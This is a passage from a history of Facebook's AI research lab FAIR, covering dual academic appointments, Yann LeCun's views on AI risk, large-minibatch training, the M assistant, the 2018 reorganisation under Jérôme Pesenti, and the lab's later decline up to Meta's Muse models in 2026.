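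Openness at FAIR therefore applied mainly to ideas and tools. These were also the things that LeCun thought rivals would have within months anyway.

### The dispute over dual affiliation

FAIR also depended on universities for staff. LeCun, Pineau and others kept their university posts under an arrangement Facebook called dual affiliation. Axios reported in September 2018 that the company had hired at least a dozen AI researchers this way.

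Some academics thought Facebook was hiring too many university researchers. In May 2018 Etzioni told GeekWire he questioned the ethics of a corporation "suddenly going after the entire NLP faculty" of a department, meaning the language researchers at the University of Washington. He believed Facebook had first offered them posts that would take up 80 percent of their time, leaving too little for teaching. His colleague Dan Weld, a computer science professor at the university, said companies were "eating the seed corn", since somebody had to train the next generation. Etzioni had an interest in the matter because he had just lost Luke Zettlemoyer to Facebook. His institute had then hired two more of the university's language researchers, though it also let them keep their university posts.

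LeCun rejected the term "brain drain". He wrote that Facebook took care not to strip universities of their best staff, and gave its choice of cities as evidence. In a longer defence on Facebook's website that July, he compared the arrangement to the way many professors of medicine, law and business work. He wrote that FAIR's professors still taught and supervised students. They also spent less time raising money, he wrote, because the company was giving millions of dollars to the universities it hired from. Their students gained access to far more computing power.

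The defence is reasonable for a professor who spends half the week at the university, as Pineau did, but weaker for LeCun himself, who spent 80 percent of his time at Facebook, according to Axios. Etzioni had objected to that same share.

The figures show a wider movement of academics out of universities but do not isolate Facebook's part in it. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 42 AI academics left North American universities for industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech and the University of Washington had lost the most since 2004, and Facebook had hired part-time professors from all three. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a study which found that after AI professors left, graduates of their universities founded fewer and weaker AI start-ups, which also raised less early funding. The effect was largest for start-ups in deep learning.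 This supports Weld's concern about training, but it does not test LeCun's claim that a professor who stays part-time does less harm than one who leaves altogether.

### LeCun on the risks of AI

In February 2014, soon after he started at Facebook, LeCun discussed the long-term future of AI in an interview with Piatetsky (2014), *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*. He expected machines to rival human intelligence eventually, but he did not believe in the singularity, the idea that AI will improve at an ever faster rate until it far surpasses humans. He said that progress that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He thought that futurists left out the friction that slows real processes. He compared researchers with a new technique to drivers who feel as if they are on a motorway, but are in thick fog and may be in a car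 park with a brick wall at the far end.

LeCun was still saying much the same three years later. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, reported that he expected human-level AI to be decades away and thought an attack by hostile robots even less likely. Language models have since advanced much faster than that timeline suggested.

LeCun paid more attention to problems that existing systems could cause. In 2016 he helped found the Partnership on AI, a group in which companies and others discuss good practice. In a Q&A in *Communications of the ACM*, he said questions about the ethics of testing and the reliability of AI went beyond any single company. He also thought machines could make less biased decisions than people if their developers took care to keep bias out.

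His belief in shared research also shaped his view of risk. He told Popular Science that the film plot in which "some isolated guy in Alaska" builds a working AI far ahead of everyone else was "completely impossible". He said the problem was too big for one person or even one large company. The near-tie with DeepMind in 2014 fits this view. But the labs stayed close partly because they published so much, and a company that stopped publishing but kept reading everyone else's papers could pull ahead. His argument also doesn't account for the possibility that several labs reach a dangerous capability at about the same time.

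## Research, products and the change of leadership in 2018

FAIR did not build products. A separate group, Applied Machine Learning (AML), led by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, did much of the work of turning FAIR's research into product features. Until January 2018, he and LeCun each reported to Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, and neither managed the other's staff.

### How results crossed over

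AML had to make machine learning work for a huge number of users. LeCun told Quartz that many AML staff worked closely with Facebook's infrastructure division so that the company's code and servers could translate posts, tag photos and rank the news feed as fast as possible.

AML's Language Technology team, led by Alan Packer, handled translation, speech recognition and language understanding. It worked with FAIR but developed and released its own software. When Popular Science visited in 2015, 330 million people were using its translations, which covered 493 directions (English to French and French to English count as two). Most of the content on Facebook was in English, but more than half of its users did not speak the language. The team updated every language monthly, partly to keep up with slang, and had recently taught the software a new expression that French football fans were using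 for "wow".

FAIR also worked on translation, but over a longer period. It set out early on to beat statistical translation, then the best method available, and took three years to build a convolutional network that was fast and accurate enough. Its researchers described the network in a 2017 paper. According to Facebook, it ran nine times as fast as recurrent networks and was as accurate as the best of them. It also handled abbreviations better, and could translate "tmrw" into Spanish as "mañana". Facebook's switch to neural networks made its translations 11 percent more accurate on average and 2.5 times as fast, though these figures cover the whole switch, not just FAIR's design.

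Computer vision moved faster. In 2017 FAIR researchers won a best-paper award for Mask R-CNN, a program that finds each object in a picture and traces its outline. FAIR built it into Detectron, a set of vision tools it released for anyone to use. By the end of 2018 Facebook was using this work to describe photos to people with impaired sight and to detect objectionable content.

Some projects were useful to the company before the research was finished. FAIR's Embed the World gave related photos, posts, comments and videos similar vectors, as fastText does for words. The program could link two photographs of the same place or determine whether a text described a scene. In 2015 Facebook was already using it in a limited way to track hashtags. FAIR later developed FAISS, a library for finding similar vectors among billions, from an internal project on users' preferences.

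### From fast training to 3.5 billion images

The clearest case of FAIR and AML building on each other's work began with an effort to train networks faster. In 2017 FAIR researchers trained a network on ImageNet, the standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, in under an hour. That was about ten times as fast as anyone had managed before.

Researchers can train a network faster by dividing the images among many processors. Each processor calculates how the weights should change for its own images, and the program averages the results before adjusting the weights. The images used for each adjustment are called a minibatch. A larger minibatch lets more processors work at once, but it also means fewer adjustments in each pass through the data, which had usually made networks less accurate.

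An ordinary adjustment looks like this:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla \ell(x,w_t)$$

Here w stands for the weights and B for a minibatch of n images. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the error on image x changes as the weights change. The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment.

If the minibatch becomes k times larger, one large adjustment replaces k small ones. Together, the small adjustments subtract η/n times the sum of the gradients for all kn images. The large adjustment divides the same sum by kn instead of n, so it is k times too small. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the learning rate, η, by k.

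This works only if the gradients stay roughly the same over those k small adjustments, which they do not at the start of training, when the weights are changing quickly. The researchers therefore began with a low learning rate and raised it gradually, a step they called warm-up. With both changes, they could increase the minibatch from the usual 256 images to 8,192, spread over 256 graphics processors, without losing accuracy.

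AML used the extra speed to train on far more pictures. People had labelled ImageNet by hand, which is slow and expensive, so AML's researchers turned to public images that users had already tagged. Hashtags make poor labels, since someone may tag a photo of a dog with the name of a city and never mention the dog. The researchers relied on the number of images to offset these errors. They trained networks to predict the hashtags, then trained them further on ImageNet's cleaner labels.

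The largest set had 3.5 billion images and 17,000 hashtags. The best network trained on a smaller set of about 940 million images, whose hashtags matched ImageNet's categories, so choosing suitable hashtags mattered as well as collecting more pictures. With one guess per picture, this network identified 85.4 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, a record at the time. Hinton's network had needed five guesses per picture to do about as well in 2012.

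Facebook, which was celebrating the lab's fifth anniversary and had reason to be generous, wrote that the two results showed "the clear value of a partnership between FAIR and AML". The example supports that claim, because FAIR's faster training made experiments on this scale practical and AML carried them out.

### The assistant M

LeCun's claim that a working idea could reach users within a month was plausible for something like photo tagging, where Facebook could add a better program to a service people already used. That month did not include the time needed to make the idea work, which was three years for translation.

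In August 2015, Facebook introduced M, a personal assistant meant to carry out whole tasks, such as booking a flight and planning the trip. One employee had it arrange visits from several moving companies for estimates. When M did not understand a request, a human "AI trainer" took over, and the program learned from what the trainer did. M belonged to David Marcus's Messenger team and ran on software from Wit.ai, a start-up that Facebook had bought that year.

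The trainers also made M a safe place to try out FAIR's research, because they could catch mistakes before users saw them. Alex LeBrun, who led the Wit.ai team, said that anything FAIR had ready to test would "surface in M". He hoped that within three years M could call a cable company and wait on hold.

Facebook closed M, which it described as an experiment, in January 2018. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* reported that M had only ever been available to a small group of people in California, and that LeCun had described the language research intended for M as FAIR's biggest project. M could reach users quickly only because human trainers did the parts that the program could not, and more users would have meant more work for them.

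The idea itself was sound. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that works across apps and continues tasks in the background (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*).

### The reorganisation of January 2018

On 23 January 2018, Quartz reported that Facebook had hired Jérôme Pesenti to oversee both FAIR and AML. Pesenti had co-founded a company that IBM bought, and then led the development of IBM's Watson platform. He came to Facebook from the British AI company BenevolentAI. The new reporting lines were as follows:

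| Person | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Director of FAIR, reporting to Schroepfer | Chief AI Scientist, reporting to Pesenti |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of AML, reporting to Schroepfer | Head of AML, reporting to Pesenti |
| Jérôme Pesenti | Not at Facebook | Vice president of AI, reporting to Schroepfer |

AML's infrastructure engineers moved to Facebook's main infrastructure division. The rest of AML was to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects and bring the results into Facebook, Instagram and the virtual-reality company Oculus.

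LeCun told Quartz that Facebook made the change because it was using deep learning in more of its systems and Schroepfer "no longer has the bandwidth" to supervise two AI groups himself. The company needed one person to oversee research, development and the connection with products. LeCun also thought his own strength was in research, especially setting goals and working with researchers on new methods. He was "quite happy" to give up managing more than a hundred people. He had helped with the search and said Facebook chose Pesenti for his experience in research, management and product development.

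Quartz reported that Pesenti was replacing LeCun as head of FAIR. LeCun disputed this, according to Analytics India Magazine, saying that Pesenti was taking a new post and that FAIR's management had already changed several months earlier. The magazine's article does not name the person who had taken over.

Facebook's spokesman supported parts of both versions. Aiello reported in *Facebook hires the scientist who helped build IBM Watson* that the spokesman called Pesenti's role newly created but said LeCun was leaving the director's post. The spokesman also said "several leaders from the FAIR group" would report to Pesenti, which suggests that LeCun was no longer the only person running the lab.

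The press was therefore right that LeCun had stopped being director, but wrong to treat Pesenti's job as the same one. Pesenti also had authority over AML, which LeCun never had. The date LeCun gave up day-to-day management is less certain. Quartz, which had interviewed him, wrote that this work would "now fall to Pesenti", but LeCun's correction puts the change in 2017. The accounts also differ on whether he was giving up his role as a public advocate for AI. Quartz listed it among the duties he was glad to hand over, while Analytics India Magazine listed it among those he was keeping.

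### Human-level AI as a goal

LeCun and Pesenti described the purpose of the research differently. LeCun had founded FAIR with the explicit aim of creating human-like intelligence. In 2015 he told Popular Science that even the best AI systems were "dumb" because they had no common sense. A person who hears that a man picked up a bottle and left the room can infer that he probably stood up, walked to the door and opened it, and that the bottle is no longer in the room. A program had this information only if someone supplied it. LeCun wanted machines to learn such things by observation, as people do, but admitted that his lab had many ideas for this that "just don't work that well".

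Two years after taking over, Pesenti told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Pesenti thought it was a mistake to see human intelligence as a single, general-purpose system, and he disliked the term's association with the singularity. He preferred narrower goals, such as building programs that could transfer a skill from one task to another or learn from less data.

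LeCun's and Pesenti's views were closer than this suggests. LeCun also rejects the singularity and considers the term AGI misleading, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. He too wanted machines to learn from less data. But LeCun saw these abilities as steps towards machines as intelligent as people, while Pesenti treated them as goals in themselves. In public, Facebook kept to LeCun's view. In December 2018, under Pesenti, it wrote that FAIR still aimed to understand intelligence and make machines much more intelligent.

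FAIR's work became more urgent for Facebook after the 2016 US presidential election, when the company came under pressure to remove hate speech, bullying and disinformation. Facebook had too many users to do this by hand, and reliable automatic methods did not exist, so FAIR had to help develop them. Schroepfer told Kahn that this had created "a much clearer path to impact for certain kinds of technologies".

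Pesenti named the four FAIR technologies that had helped the business most: PyTorch, automatic translation, a system for recognising objects in images, and RoBERTa, a language program that Facebook used to find hate speech and bullying. RoBERTa offered a way to moderate languages such as Burmese, which had too little text to train a separate program. FAIR had started work on at least three of the four while LeCun was still director, so the list is as much evidence for the original arrangement as for the new one.

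### What became of FAIR

Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes later ran FAIR as co-managing directors. Meta moved the lab into its virtual-reality division in 2022, and Pineau led FAIR alone from 2023. In January 2024, Meta combined the lab with the team that made its generative AI products.

Pineau announced her resignation in April 2025. Former employees told Goldman that Meta now favoured products over open-ended research and gave FAIR less computing power. One said the lab was "dying a slow death". Meta replied that its commitment remained strong, and LeCun called the moment "more like a new beginning". Rob Fergus returned from Google DeepMind in May to succeed Pineau.

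In June Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI. FAIR became one of its four groups, and LeCun had to report to Wang, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, as Roth reported in *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division*.

LeCun left in November and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* that LeCun wanted to develop "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave from video and spatial data. LeCun doubted that language models would ever reason and plan as well as people, while Zuckerberg was investing heavily in them.

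Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher at Berkeley, became a vice-president of AI research at Meta in June 2026 but did not take over FAIR. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) identified Fergus as FAIR's head that month.

Meta still releases some of its models. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence, with weights that anyone can download. In October it did the same with the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, but set some limits on commercial use (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta offers its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, through its own services.
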